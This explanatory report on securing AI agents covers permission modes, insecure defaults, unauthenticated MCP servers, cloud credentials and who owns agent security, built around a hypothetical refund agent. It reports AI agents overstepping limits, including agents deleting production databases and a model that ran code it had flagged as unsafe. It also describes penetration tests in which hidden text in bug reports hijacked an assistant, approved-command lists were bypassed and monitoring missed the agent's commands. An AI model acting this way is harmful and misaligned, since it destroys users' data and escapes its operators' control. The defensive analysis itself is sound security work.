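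Anthropic is applying the same default to agents that others build on its service. On 4 November, it changed its setup guide for hosted agents so that their built-in tools start with automated review unless the engineer opts out. An engineer who built the refund agent there would get automated review without having to choose it.

### Pinning the setting for a whole company

An administrator can overrule these defaults through managed settings, a configuration that users cannot override. For a company that wants manual approval and no way around it, the relevant lines would be:

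```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "defaultMode": "default",
    "disableAutoMode": "disable",
    "disableBypassPermissionsMode": "disable"
  }
}
```

The value "default" means manual approval, which is confusing because manual approval is no longer the default. That line sets only the mode a terminal session starts in, and users can still switch modes, as Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains. The next line removes automated review, and the last removes the option to bypass all checks.

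When automated review is on, Claude Code ignores users' broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command, because those commands would otherwise skip the reviewer. The rules apply again when the session changes to another mode. If 100 engineers had the habits of Anthropic's command-line users, about 48 of them would have such a rule. Forcing all 100 back to manual approval would leave those 48 with neither a reviewer nor a prompt for most dangerous commands, so an administrator would have to deal with the rules as well as the mode.

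A company can also keep automated review and require a person's approval for a few actions. For example, an "ask" rule makes Claude Code stop for approval before it pushes code to a shared server, and a "deny" rule blocks a command in every mode. This seems better than manual approval for everything, because reviewers get few enough prompts to read them. The platform team has to know which commands matter, however. The rules match the command as written, so an agent might reach the same result with a different command, and the company still needs to remove the agent's access to anything it shouldn't reach.

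### How three companies divided the choice

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how three customers decided which actions need approval, and from whom. Anthropic published the accounts to promote auto mode, so they leave out companies that tried it and gave up, but they still show who decided what.

At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, security and legal concerns ruled out skipping permission checks, and engineers hated approving every prompt. One engineer, Kai Zhou, started building an automated reviewer that approved routine actions about 90% of the time and sent sensitive ones to a person on Slack. He dropped it when Anthropic released its version. Nuro's engineers block the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletes, in their own settings. Zhou now leaves agents running overnight, but he returns to manual approval when an agent reviews other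 people's code for him, so he can read each review before it goes out.

Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, put more of the limits in shared infrastructure. Its agents connect to many outside tools through a company-run proxy that inspects prompts and restricts tools, so an agent's permissions are already narrow when automated review begins. Individual engineers still choose how to work. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer, switches out of automated review when he works on production infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. He told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens". About 10% of sessions since mid-May included a blocked action. Gusto takes this as proof that the reviewer is useful, but the figure doesn't separate correct blocks from mistaken ones.

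Garner Health made the choice centrally, using managed settings to make automated review the default for all 550 employees, most of whom are presumably not engineers and would struggle to judge a shell command. Teams that handle core intellectual property adjusted the reviewer to suit their work. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering there, credits standard workflows and telemetry (automatic records of what the agents do) for the company's confidence. He set his own agent never to send messages or emails without him.

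In all three companies, someone other than the individual user blocked the worst options, and users could set stricter limits for their own sensitive work. Zhou and Magnussen both kept a person in charge of any communication with other people. A reviewer that looks for destroyed data or leaked secrets may not flag an email that is merely embarrassing.

### Approvals for the refund agent

The online shop cannot copy these arrangements directly. No user is present to approve the refund agent's actions, so any approval request joins a queue while a customer waits. Claude Code's automated reviewer treats the user's messages as the record of what the user has authorised, but the refund agent receives messages from strangers. If the shop's reviewer treated "please refund all my orders" as authorisation, a dishonest customer could approve their own refund. The shop should have the reviewer check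 each refund against the order record and the refund policy, without showing it the customer's messages.

People should review only the cases that the enforced limits don't settle. Suppose ten customers a day have a fair claim above the £50 cap, and another 20 reach the agent after it has used up its daily total of £2,000. At five minutes each, those 30 decisions take two and a half hours, whereas a one-minute glance at every ticket would take almost 17 hours. Five minutes is enough to open the order and look at a photograph of the broken kettle. The approver should see the order and photograph along with the amount, since a prompt with only "refund £80?" would be as uninformative as the name of a script.

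The approver should work in customer service, for the same reason that the head of customer service should decide what the agent may do without approval. The AI engineer would be a poor choice because unresolved tickets count against the agent, which gives the engineer a reason to approve. The platform security engineer should approve requests to raise the cap or widen the agent's access. These requests are rare, and granting one affects every later ticket.

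The shop can also use Anthropic's method to check whether its approvers are still paying attention. Once a week, someone could add an obviously bad refund to the queue, on a test account that cannot pay out, and record whether the approver refuses it. If approvers miss most of these, the shop should send them fewer cases or lower the amount the agent can pay.

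## How insecure default settings arise and how common they are

So far, the online shop has deliberately chosen each of the refund agent's settings. Many agents instead run on their default settings, which tend to suit someone who is trying the software for the first time, wants it to work within minutes and has nothing valuable connected to it.

### From a demonstration to a live service

Suppose the refund agent began as a demonstration. The AI engineer copied a quick-start template and filled it with invented orders. The template's order-lookup server answered requests from any machine so that the engineer wouldn't have to work out network addresses. The agent's payment key had full access, but only to a test account. The harness included a sandbox, but it was off by default and the engineer left it off. These choices were sensible on a laptop with no real data.

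The head of customer service liked the demonstration and asked to try it on real tickets the following week. The engineer connected the real order database and swapped in the real payment key. No other setting changed, but the look-up server would now give a customer's address to anyone who could reach it.

Each group could reasonably think the other had dealt with this. The AI engineer knew the company had a firewall and assumed it kept strangers from reaching the server. The platform security engineer had approved the cloud account a year earlier, when it hosted only the website, and assumed any new service would check who was calling. Somebody added "tighten permissions" to the post-launch task list, but by the time anyone got to it, customer service depended on the agent.

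The shop is hypothetical, but software makers often rely on the same assumption. *InferD* (2026), which describes a decoy server for studying attacks on AI systems, notes that AI serving software often ships on the assumption of a trusted network and leaves isolation to whoever runs it. Ray, a system for spreading AI work over many machines, has a control panel with no login because its makers expect it to be behind a firewall. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, accepts only local connections by default, but its documented set-up for several users opens it to the whole network, so an operator can follow the manual and still be exposed.

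Insecure defaults spread when people copy the same setup. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), a study of Ollama servers reachable from the internet, points to quick-start commands, container images and cloud templates as the likely routes. Docker, a common tool for running containers, makes a published service reachable on all of the machine's network addresses unless the user names one, so a command that omits the address creates the same exposure for everyone who pastes it. The study also found that operators very rarely upgraded these servers in place, which suggests that few of them returned to the settings either.

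### IBM Research's two penetration tests

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* describes two that a team at IBM Research carried out in 2025 on proprietary agent products. Such products usually go through stricter code review than open-source ones, so the team thought they might have fewer weaknesses. The testers found much the same kinds of weakness as in open-source products, then asked the developers what protection they had relied on.

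One product was an assistant for GitHub, a site where developers store code and report bugs. When a developer put a special tag on a bug report, the assistant looked for the faulty code and proposed a repair. It could also write the repair as a code change for the developer to approve. People without permission to change the code could file bug reports, so the assistant read text from strangers. The testers had access to its source code and attacked a copy in an isolated pre-production environment.

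The testers found that a stranger's bug report could change the fix the assistant recommended and make the assistant run the attacker's commands on its host machine. From there, the testers could reach cloud storage that held copies of other repositories connected to the service.

The developers had relied on three protections, the first of which was the user's consent. They said that anyone who tagged a bug report was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But the testers could write instructions that the model read even though they did not show up on the web page, so the person who tagged the report could not know what tagging it would set off.

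The developers had also restricted the assistant to a list of approved commands. They chose commands the agent had often used in benchmark tests and left out any they considered dangerous, such as the one that deletes files. But several commands on the list can start other programs, and the testers used them to do so. Like the shop's test on last month's tickets, the list was based on what the agent needed for legitimate work rather than on what an attacker could do.

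Finally, the developers trusted the company's existing cloud infrastructure, which had hosted ordinary applications and had logging and monitoring to detect unusual behaviour. But the agent's commands came from a trusted internal service instead of an outside address, so the monitoring did not flag them. The agent's container was also too weakly isolated to keep the testers in.

The other product was a platform on which users could design their own agents. It had grown out of a chat playground for experimenting with a model. Users could give an agent ready-made tools, including one that ran Python code, or write their own. The platform's developers set few security restrictions because they assumed that users would add safeguards before putting an agent into production. Yet users could publish an agent directly from the platform to a public address without adding any.

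The testers could run system commands on the platform through both kinds of tool. In one case, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe and ran it anyway. Custom tools could run without the model, so it offered no protection there. The containers held sensitive files and let programs connect to any outside address. They also kept data from earlier sessions, so one user might find another's. Even a careful user could hardly have fixed these problems, because they were in the platform's own containers.

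These accounts are the most direct evidence of how unsafe settings end up in products, because the developers explained their reasoning soon after the tests. But they cover only two products, and the paper reports the developers' answers briefly. It also does not say how the teams were organised or whether a platform security engineer had reviewed either product, so it does not show that a gap between AI engineers and platform security engineers was the cause.

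### What OpenClaw's users leave switched off

The best count of agent settings in use comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tested defences on the OpenClaw assistant. The sandbox stopped the attack in their tests. To find out how many people had turned it on, they searched GitHub on 27 April 2026 for public OpenClaw configuration files and found 104 in 88 repositories. After they removed duplicates and files they could not process, 82 remained.

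| Kind of file | Number | Restricted commands | Sandbox on | Login protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backups of configurations that had been in use | 36 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Active deployments | 14 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Community templates for Docker | 7 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| All files, including other templates | 82 | 3 | 0 | 51 |

Login protection controls who can connect to the assistant but not what the assistant does after its owner has connected, so it does not help if the assistant reads a web page with a planted instruction. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the 29 people with a login had thought about security and protected the wrong boundary. That may be right, but some of them may have accepted whatever their template or installer set up, in which case the figure of 29 also reflects how defaults persist.

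Templates did little to correct this. Zhang and colleagues downloaded 393 templates for the file that sets the assistant's personality and rules, and 216 contained no security instructions. The other 177 mostly had privacy rules, such as never recording passwords. All the templates were plain text, and neither collection included a configuration file, so anyone who copied a template got model-level controls at best.

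Some users tried to use enforced controls and found them faulty. The researchers identified 14 reports of failures in OpenClaw's approval system between February and April 2026. In one, a user permanently approved a harmless command that prints the user's name and, in doing so, unknowingly approved the whole command shell. Another report described a security setting that had no effect in a particular release.

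Even if the 36 backups in the survey were a random sample, finding no sandbox among them would be compatible with a true rate of sandbox use of nearly 10%. The sample is not random, because it comes from people who put their configuration on a public website, which careful operators are probably less likely to do. OpenClaw is a personal assistant, so most of these files probably belong to individuals and reveal little about companies with security staff. The files also can't show whether someone ran the whole assistant on a spare computer or in a container, which would provide some of the same protection.

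*Scanning the Harness* (2026), a larger scan of public set-ups for coding agents, found fewer problems, with a security exposure in 409 set-ups, or 15.4%. Only 2.5% gave the agent a broad right to run commands. The most common exposure, at 9.8%, was a connection to an outside tool without a fixed version, so the agent would load whatever was published next by the tool's maker or by someone who had stolen the maker's password.

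The two results are closer than they look, because the OpenClaw survey by Zhang and colleagues counted missing protections, while the scan counted risky settings that someone had written down. If a file left the command settings blank, the survey would count it as missing a protection, but the scan would find no broad grant in it. The agent's permissions would then depend on the vendor's default.

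### Open, partly open and closed defaults

Vendors have chosen very different defaults. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compared 21 agent products as they stood in April 2026. Most of the examples below are coding agents.

| Default | What the agent can do before the user changes anything | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Everything its user's account can do | Aider, which has no sandbox |
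| Partly open | Common actions go ahead, and riskier ones need approval | Cursor, which edits files freely but asks before running shell commands; Claude Code |
| Closed | Only actions within a narrow boundary | OpenAI's Codex, which works in one folder with the network off; Google's Gemini CLI; GitHub's Copilot CLI, which asks the user to trust each folder |
| Tiered | Different layers have different defaults | OpenClaw; Amazon Bedrock |

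Claude Code has since moved to automated review, so the comparison is already out of date for one of the most widely used products.

Wang and colleagues write that open defaults were behind every public incident they collected. In one, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database in July 2025, which they trace to a sandbox that allowed changes to production systems during a development task. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because their examples of open defaults include optional modes that a user has to turn on, such as one in Copilot CLI that skips all approvals. Also, Amazon's Kiro, which is not among the 21 products, deleted a live environment even though Amazon says it asks for authorisation by default.

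Wang and colleagues' more useful finding is that an agent's permissions can widen after installation, which they call "scope creep". Suppose a developer starts with a closed default and the agent asks to run the project's tests. The developer clicks "always allow", because the agent will need to run them again, and does the same the next day when the agent asks to download a package and then to contact a new website. In most of these products, each permission stays in place unless the user goes back into the settings to remove it. After a few months the developer has something close to an open configuration without having chosen one. Wang and colleagues found few products that let users see how far their agent's permissions had widened.

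The drift toward broader permissions was inferred from the design of the products, without following users over time. Anthropic's finding that about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule to run shell commands without approval fits this account well. The drift is avoidable. Manus, another agent, runs in a cloud machine whose boundary stays fixed once it starts, so users cannot extend it by clicking "allow".

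Defaults matter most for settings that an ordinary user would not know to change. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) tested four OpenClaw-style agents against 16 attacks, using the recommended default settings wherever possible because a typical user would. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. All 16 worked against OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, and 11 worked against NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a container. Seven worked against IronClaw, which its developers built for security, and seven worked against Nanobot, a deliberately small agent.

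A vendor can have an ordinary reason for an unsafe default. Nanobot's sandbox works only on Linux, so its developers leave it off by default to keep the program the same on Windows and macOS. When Pirch and colleagues turned it on, as the documentation recommends, none of the five attacks that a sandbox should stop worked, whereas all five worked against OpenClaw. A Linux user who missed that recommendation would have run Nanobot without the sandbox.

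Pirch and colleagues argue that security should not depend on the user's expertise. Even experts can find OpenClaw's settings hard to summarise. Wang and colleagues class OpenClaw as tiered because it denies some actions at one layer, while the IBM team, which studied the code as of February 2026, says that the main session has no sandbox by default. Both may be accurate, since the IBM team found rules at four levels with complicated precedence between them. A user who reads about only one level could easily think OpenClaw is safer than it is.

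### Tool servers that answer anyone

The most dangerous setting in the shop's story was on the look-up server, which is separate from the agent. Many such servers now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting agents to tools and data. An MCP server offers tools that any connected agent can call, so if the server doesn't check who is connecting, any stranger can call them too.

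Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found that 3,233 of the 7,973 working MCP servers they identified (40.55%) offered their tools without any authentication. They used security search engines to find candidates and contacted each one to confirm that it was a working MCP server. A check of 100 confirmed servers turned up only one false match.

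The harm is harder to judge. Most of the open servers in the researchers' random sample were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. However, one belonged to a customer-management system that its owner had meant for internal use, and it gave anyone who connected access to more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and home addresses. Something similar could happen to the shop.

Other measurements give very different figures. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested 414 live servers in July 2026 and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth, a standard way for users to log in and grant a program limited access. Some of these servers may still have restricted access by other means, since 29% of servers in the study by Zhou and colleagues used a fixed key or token instead of OAuth, and Padilla's figure would count such servers as lacking it. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census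 of MCP servers based on scanning for risky patterns, puts unauthenticated exposure at 6.8% after correcting for the scanner's mistakes. The gap is probably due to many published servers running only on their user's own machine, whereas the search engines used by Zhou and colleagues find only servers that are already on the internet.

Most of the exposure in the census comes from three kinds of line in the code: one makes the server accept connections on every network address, one lets any website call it, and one switches off authentication. According to *Same Name, Different Server*, current templates and frameworks make these settings the easiest to use, and the simplest remedy would be for framework makers to change the defaults.

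People first used MCP to connect an assistant to tools on the same machine, so the original specification did not require authentication. A March 2025 revision made OAuth the required method for authentication over the web, but developers can still leave authentication out. Popular hosting services give each new server a public address without adding a login. A server without authentication therefore loses its only protection from strangers when its developer moves it from a laptop to one of these services.

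A server that requires a login can still be insecure. Zhou and colleagues were able to test 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every implementation.

Padilla takes the rapid turnover of servers as a sign of hasty deployment. Of 464 servers he had confirmed in one round, 41.6% had disappeared about three days later, and he compares the pace of deployment to that of a weekend project. The comparison is plausible, but a server that disappears within days may have been a demonstration that was no longer needed. Nine of those that disappeared also had critical flaws, which somebody may have found and dealt with.

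Estimates for exposed OpenClaw assistants are much less reliable. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, cites reports of more than 500,000 assistants reachable from the internet in late March 2026. Zhang and colleagues, using the project's own telemetry, estimated that more than 40,000 OpenClaw assistants were active in April. Telemetry misses anyone who turns it off, and internet scans can count one installation several times, but the figures differ by more than tenfold, which is too much to rely on either. *ASTELD* describes the same route to exposure as the MCP studies. OpenClaw's developers designed its connection point for use on one machine, and people expose it through Docker settings, through cloud hosting or on purpose.

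### Default permissions on cloud platforms

Companies that build agents on a large cloud platform avoid some of these problems, but the platform's tools also create accounts and keys with default permissions. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, examined a starter toolkit for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the AWS service for running agents. AWS promotes the toolkit's automatic set-up as instant, with one command creating everything the engineer needs. The command creates several things, including a role, the set of permissions the agent uses.

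Unit 42 found that this role, though meant for one agent, gave access to the memories and stored software of every agent in the same AWS account, and permission to start any of them. If the shop used the toolkit for the refund agent and also ran an assistant for its personnel department in the same account, an attacker who took over the refund agent could access the personnel assistant's conversations.

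Unit 42 reported the problem to AWS in November 2025. By the end of January 2026, AWS had clarified that the automatic roles ignore least privilege and "should never be used in a production system". It also added a warning to the documentation. Unit 42 mentions no change to the roles themselves. An engineer who misses the warning gets no other signal, because an agent with too many permissions works at least as well as one with only the permissions it needs. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells products for finding such problems, but AWS's statement confirms the substance of the finding.

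The clearest figure for how rarely companies change a default comes from Microsoft Azure, which creates AI resources with long-lived keys by default. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), based on data from thousands of the monitoring company's customers, found that 97% of organisations with these resources had left the keys in place. Some of these organisations may not use the keys, but even an unused key can be stolen. On Amazon Bedrock, where a long-lived key is one option among several, 17% of organisations used one. The two percentages measure different things, so comparing them does not show how large the default's effect is, but the default almost certainly leaves more organisations with long-lived keys.

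Operators are more likely to change some other defaults. Amazon's service for running groups of containers has audit logs turned off by default, but Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) found that only a little more than a quarter of these groups lacked them, so operators had turned them on for most groups. This may be because auditors ask for logs, while nobody asks about a key that has caused no trouble.

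### What happened when cloud providers changed a default

Vendors can guard against common mistakes by changing a default setting, as AWS did with its cloud storage service, Amazon S3. S3 stores files in containers called buckets, and companies have caused many large data leaks by accidentally making a bucket public. In April 2023 AWS began to block public access on every new bucket, so owners who want a public bucket now have to remove the block themselves.

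According to Datadog, the share of buckets with a public access block rose from 73% to 79% over the following year, while the share that was public barely changed, from 1.5% to 1.48%. The new default therefore seems to have mostly covered buckets that would have stayed private anyway. Among buckets without a block, the public share rose from about 5.6% to 7%, as one would expect if the blocks went mainly to harmless buckets. Datadog's data don't measure how many accidental leaks the block prevented among new buckets, which is the effect AWS wanted.

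Microsoft's change looks more successful. The company began blocking public access on new storage accounts in November 2023, and by September 2024 the public share of its storage containers had fallen from 5% to 2.6%. Part of this drop may have happened because customers added new private containers, not because they made existing ones private. By then, about 42% of containers were in accounts with a block. If all of these were new and 5% of the other 58% were still public, the overall share would be 2.9%, close to the measured figure. In that case, the change would have made storage safer for new customers while existing customers changed very little.

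A third change allows a comparison of old and new machines. Programs on an Amazon cloud machine can get the machine's credentials from a local service, and attackers have exploited the older version of this service to steal them. From late 2022, AWS made it easier to require the newer, safer version and turned the requirement on by default in one of its popular system images. In September 2024, 42% of machines launched in the previous two weeks required the safer version, compared with 10% of machines more than a year old. Growing awareness may explain part of the difference.

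The old machines are the better guide to what happens to an agent that is already running. Over a two-week period, 70% of all machines had used only the safer version, so their owners could have required it without breaking anything, but only 32% did. If OpenClaw's developers turned the sandbox on for new installations, the experience with cloud storage suggests that the assistants already running would mostly stay as they are, unless an update changed them too.

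### How far the gap between teams explains the settings

Unsafe defaults may survive because AI engineers and platform security engineers each leave them to the other. Two sources support this. In the IBM interview study, 15 of the 35 developers described some risks as another team's concern. After the penetration tests, the GitHub assistant's developers said they had relied on the existing cloud infrastructure, which other people presumably ran.

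Both sources rely on what developers told researchers. No published study appears to test whether companies that split the work between two separate groups have less secure agent settings than companies where one team does everything.

Even the penetration tests only partly support the explanation. Trusting the cloud's monitoring to cover a new kind of program is a mistake one would expect if two groups had not talked to each other. But the assistant's own developers wrote the faulty command list, which failed because they did not know, or did not check, what the approved commands could do. The playground's missing safeguards involved another division, between a platform's makers and its customers.

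The OpenClaw survey is a larger problem for the theory. None of the 36 backups had the sandbox on, yet a person who runs an assistant at home has no separate security team. The same goes for a developer who puts an MCP server online over a weekend. Unsafe settings also occur where there are no teams, so a gap between teams can't be necessary for them.

Three other causes could account for most of the evidence. The first is that vendors choose the default settings, and the Azure keys and older Amazon machines suggest that many customers never change them. The second is haste, since most respondents in Illumio's survey admitted to deploying AI tools before the safeguards were in place. The third is lack of skill. Pirch and colleagues say that stricter settings take detailed expert knowledge, and the IBM testers reach a similar conclusion about developers. They recommend ready-made sandboxes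 that a developer can add with a simple call.

Of these, vendor choice has the best support, because it explains why people with very different skills and employers end up with the same settings. The gap between teams probably matters later. A platform security engineer could recognise that the open look-up server is dangerous and close it in an afternoon. If a company employs one and the server stays open, the vendor's default explains why it was open to begin with, and the division of work may explain why the engineer never heard about it.

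Researchers could test this by counting the unsafe defaults left in place at companies that use the same harness and cloud platform, some with one team and some with two. They would have to allow for company size and how quickly each agent went live. They could also compare settings within a single company. If the gap matters, unsafe defaults should be more common among settings that both teams must help change, such as the scope of a credential, than among those one team can change alone.

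## Dividing responsibility within the organisation and with the vendor

The shop's look-up server stayed open to strangers because the AI engineer and the platform security engineer each thought the other had secured it. If the shop had named one accountable owner for the server, neither could have made that assumption. Many companies have not settled who owns security decisions for their agents, and a vendor often runs part of the system.

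### Who owns agent security now

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals about this in January 2026. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports the results. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Later that year, Sounil Yu and Lenny Zeltser surveyed over 300 security professionals about how their organisations secure AI. Zeltser's public invitation asked readers to pass the survey to a colleague who owned AI security, so the sample probably favours organisations that have someone in that role.

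Two other surveys covered related questions. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people. The research firm Enterprise Management Associates surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for the security company Cequence, according to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026).

| Question | Most common answer | No clear owner, or don't know | Source |
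|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides how agents log in and what they can reach? | Security team, 28% | 9% | Baron |
| Who answers for an agent's unintended action? | Security or IT, 28%, followed by engineering, 25%, and business owners, 18% | 15% | Baron |
| Who is primarily accountable for AI security decisions? | CISO or central security, under half | About a quarter | Zeltser |
| Who approves putting an agent into production? | Chief information officer (CIO) or CTO, 54.5% | Not reported | SecureWorld |
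| Who is ultimately responsible for AI? | Board or executives, 28% | 20% | ISACA |

In Yu and Zeltser's survey, one in eight respondents described accountability as shared among several leaders with no primary owner, and another one in eight said their organisation had not yet established it.

Surveys give different answers partly because they ask different questions. CISOs or chief security officers approve only 15.8% of agent launches. But in another Cloud Security Alliance survey, reported in Help Net Security's *Governance maturity defines enterprise AI confidence*, more than half of respondents named security teams as the main owners of protecting AI systems. If both figures are roughly right, many security teams have to protect agents that somebody else decided to launch.

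Baron's survey contains a similar mismatch. Security, IT and identity teams together decide agents' access at 56% of organisations, but only 28% of respondents said security or IT would be accountable for an unintended action. This may be reasonable, because the AI engineer should be accountable for some unintended actions, such as a wrong refund caused by poor instructions. The respondents also worked in IT and security, and may be less likely than engineers to hold their own teams accountable. With 228 respondents, the three-point gap between security and engineering could easily be due to chance.

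Some companies hold more than one party primarily accountable for the security risks of AI. When the security company Check Point asked who was primarily accountable, 44% of respondents chose the CISO or security team, 40% a cross-departmental committee and 36% the CIO or other heads of IT, TechInformed reports. These figures add up to 120%, so some respondents must have chosen more than one.

Weak evidence links unclear accountability to weaker security. Respondents whose organisations had not established accountability were about twice as likely to report no dedicated control for any AI asset as those whose CISO was accountable. Zeltser infers that many of these organisations have not yet made a deliberate decision about securing AI. However, only about 40 respondents were in the group without established accountability, and a company that barely uses AI might have neither an owner nor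 a control. The research firm IANS found that long-term confidence about AI risk was associated with clear accountability, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Confidence is a poor measure of security, though. In the Cequence survey, 94% of leaders were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% said their agents received least-privilege access.

### Security owns everything

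A company can put its security team in charge of agents deliberately or by default. Nandakumara, the Illumio vice president, told Help Net Security that making security the default owner of business decisions is a mistake, but that this happens "when nobody else is named".

Deliberately making the security team responsible for agent security has advantages. The team already plans for attackers, it can apply the same rules to every agent, and auditors know whom to ask. This would suit a bank with three agents that move money, because a slow review costs much less than a mistake.

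The arrangement fails when the security team is responsible for agents but doesn't have the means to control them. According to Backslash Security's *The 2026 SANS AI Survey* (2026), a sponsor's summary, 76% of security teams have a governance role for AI, but only 36% have a formal AI risk programme. The security team also doesn't know which calls an agent needs to make or what a late refund costs the business.

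The review workload grows with the number of agents. Suppose each agent changes once a month in a way that needs a review, and each review takes two working days. Reviewing three agents would take six days a month, but reviewing 20 would take 40, about two people's full-time work. Nearly 40% of the companies in the Cequence survey run more than 20 agents. If the security team can't keep up, some AI engineers will stop asking for reviews.

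### The building team owns its agent

In a firm with five engineers, whoever builds the refund agent also has to secure it, because there is nobody else to do it. That engineer knows which calls the agent makes and can fix a bad setting the same afternoon, but cannot assume that another team closed the look-up server.

But nobody checks the engineer's judgement. The engineer's success depends on resolved tickets, and the engineer also decides whether the agent keeps its broad payment key. A small firm can partly make up for this by setting caps in the services it buys and paying an outsider to test the agent once before launch.

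In a larger company, each team would also have to solve the same problems again. In Baron's survey, 27% of respondents said that login and credential handling for a typical agent took at least four days of engineering, and another 32% did not know how long it took. Baron suggests that when the work takes days, shared accounts and long-lived credentials become "pragmatic shortcuts". Teams under pressure could each take different shortcuts, and the company would have no single place to correct them.

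### A platform team supplies the environment

A platform team can build the sandbox, the credential service and the logging once, and AI engineers can then build their agents inside that environment. Dabirsiaghi proposed something similar when he urged security teams to build the fast route themselves.

AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* argues for one part of this, a gateway through which all the agents reach their tools. It says that managing tool access separately for each agent creates an "unmanageable combinatorial explosion". If ten agents each use the same eight tools, a company has 80 connections to secure, while with a gateway it has 18, one for each agent and one for each tool. AWS sells such a gateway, but the arithmetic is the same for any gateway.

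Even with the gateway, somebody has to decide whether each of the ten agents may use each of the eight tools, and the platform team can't do that without the AI engineers. Those decisions also have to be kept up to date. Among the companies in the Cequence survey that restricted agents to an approved list of MCP connections, only 49% had a dedicated team that regularly maintained and audited the list.

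Mistakes in a shared environment spread to the agents built in it. The AWS starter toolkit that Unit 42 examined, a ready-made environment, gave every agent's role access to the other agents in the same account. An environment that lacks something engineers need will also push them to build outside it.

Whether the environment is worth building depends on the number of agents. If it takes 60 working days to build and saves five days on each agent, the company recovers that time with its twelfth agent, or later once it counts upkeep. A company with fewer agents would do better to rent an environment from a cloud provider.

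### The business owner answers for outcomes and the CISO for limits

Nandakumara would hold the business leader who approved an agent accountable for its outcomes. The CISO would own the guardrails, meaning what the agent can access, what it may do and how quickly someone can stop it. In the shop, the head of customer service would answer for a wrongly refused refund, and the security side would answer for a payment key that allowed too much.

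Deloitte, the consulting firm, recommends a similar arrangement with more owners. Each significant use of AI would have a business owner, a technical owner and a risk oversight owner, along with a map of who can approve the launch, who can pause the system and whom to consult. Deloitte adds that one accountable owner makes clear who is ultimately responsible. Without one, responsibility would remain unclear when the three owners disagreed.

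This arrangement makes the person who benefits from the agent bear the consequences of its failures, which gives them a reason to weigh its benefits against its risks. But a business owner may approve something they don't understand. APRA (2026), which supervises Australia's banks, insurers and pension funds, found that even the boards of large firms relied too much on vendors' presentations and did not examine the main AI risks closely enough. A head of customer service is unlikely to examine those risks any better without help.

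It also requires a CISO or someone who does that job. In Deloitte's survey of 662 technology leaders at organisations with revenues of at least $1 billion, only 49% had a CISO, up from 31% in 2023. The arrangement therefore suits large companies, especially regulated ones, whose departments have their own budgets.

A company can have both a business owner for the agent and a platform team. The platform team decides how to enforce a limit, and the business owner decides whether the agent is worth having within that limit. The shop already has a head of customer service and a platform security engineer, so this combination would fit it well.

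### An ownership table for the refund agent

Under that combination, the shop could divide the decisions like this:

| Decision | Accountable owner | Consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tests | AI engineer | Head of customer service, on refund policy and tone; platform security engineer, on attacks to test |
| Tool list | AI engineer | Platform security engineer; whoever runs each system that a tool reaches |
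| Credentials | Platform security engineer | AI engineer, who supplies the list of calls; payments team |
| Network | Platform security engineer | AI engineer |
| Approval thresholds, including the refund cap and daily total | Head of customer service | Platform security engineer, who must also approve any increase; finance |
| Logs | Platform security engineer | AI engineer; whoever handles customer privacy |
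| Emergency stop | Platform security engineer | Head of customer service, whose staff take over the tickets; AI engineer |
| Later changes | AI engineer | The owner of every decision that the change affects |

The owner of the emergency stop is responsible for whether it works, but other people should be able to use it. The head of customer service, who asked for the agent and can decide that it is no longer worth running, should be the accountable owner of the agent as a whole.

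Someone also needs to be responsible for shutting down an agent. In the Cequence survey, companies had paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned 30% of their agent pilots. SecureWorld reports that most of these had real credentials that nobody cleaned up. When the head of customer service shuts down the refund agent, the platform security engineer should have to confirm that its payment credential no longer works.

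Two rows are likely to cause arguments. One is the tool list, which a platform security engineer could reasonably want to own. OpenAI advises companies to treat each tool as a grant of capability instead of a convenience, and security engineers usually decide on such grants. They are also more likely to notice that two harmless tools, such as an order look-up and an email service, can leak data when combined.

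The AI engineer should still own the tool list, because the platform security engineer can block a dangerous tool without owning the list. A tool that reaches the order database can't work without a credential, and a tool that fetches web pages can't work without network access. The platform security engineer controls both. Tools that need neither, such as one that adds up prices, are mostly harmless. If the platform security engineer also owned the list, the AI engineer would need permission to add even those.

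This only works if the platform security engineer considers the agent's other tools before issuing a credential. Tools can also change after approval. OpenAI warns that an update may give a read-only connection the ability to write, and advises keeping the new ability blocked until the appropriate owner has reviewed it. The AI engineer is accountable for later changes but may not hear about a vendor's overnight update, so the gateway should block it automatically.

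The approval thresholds are harder to assign because the same limit applies to attackers and honest customers. Suppose the head of customer service wants to raise the refund cap from £50 to £100. Ten customers a day have a fair claim above £50, and perhaps six of those claims are under £100, averaging £75. The agent could then settle these six, saving staff half an hour a day.

But the six refunds would use £450 of the £2,000 daily total. The agent would reach that limit earlier, leaving about 18 more customers with £25 claims to wait for a person. Staff would handle 42 cases a day instead of 30. To gain anything, the shop would also have to raise the daily total to £2,450, which adds £450 to the most it could lose in a day.

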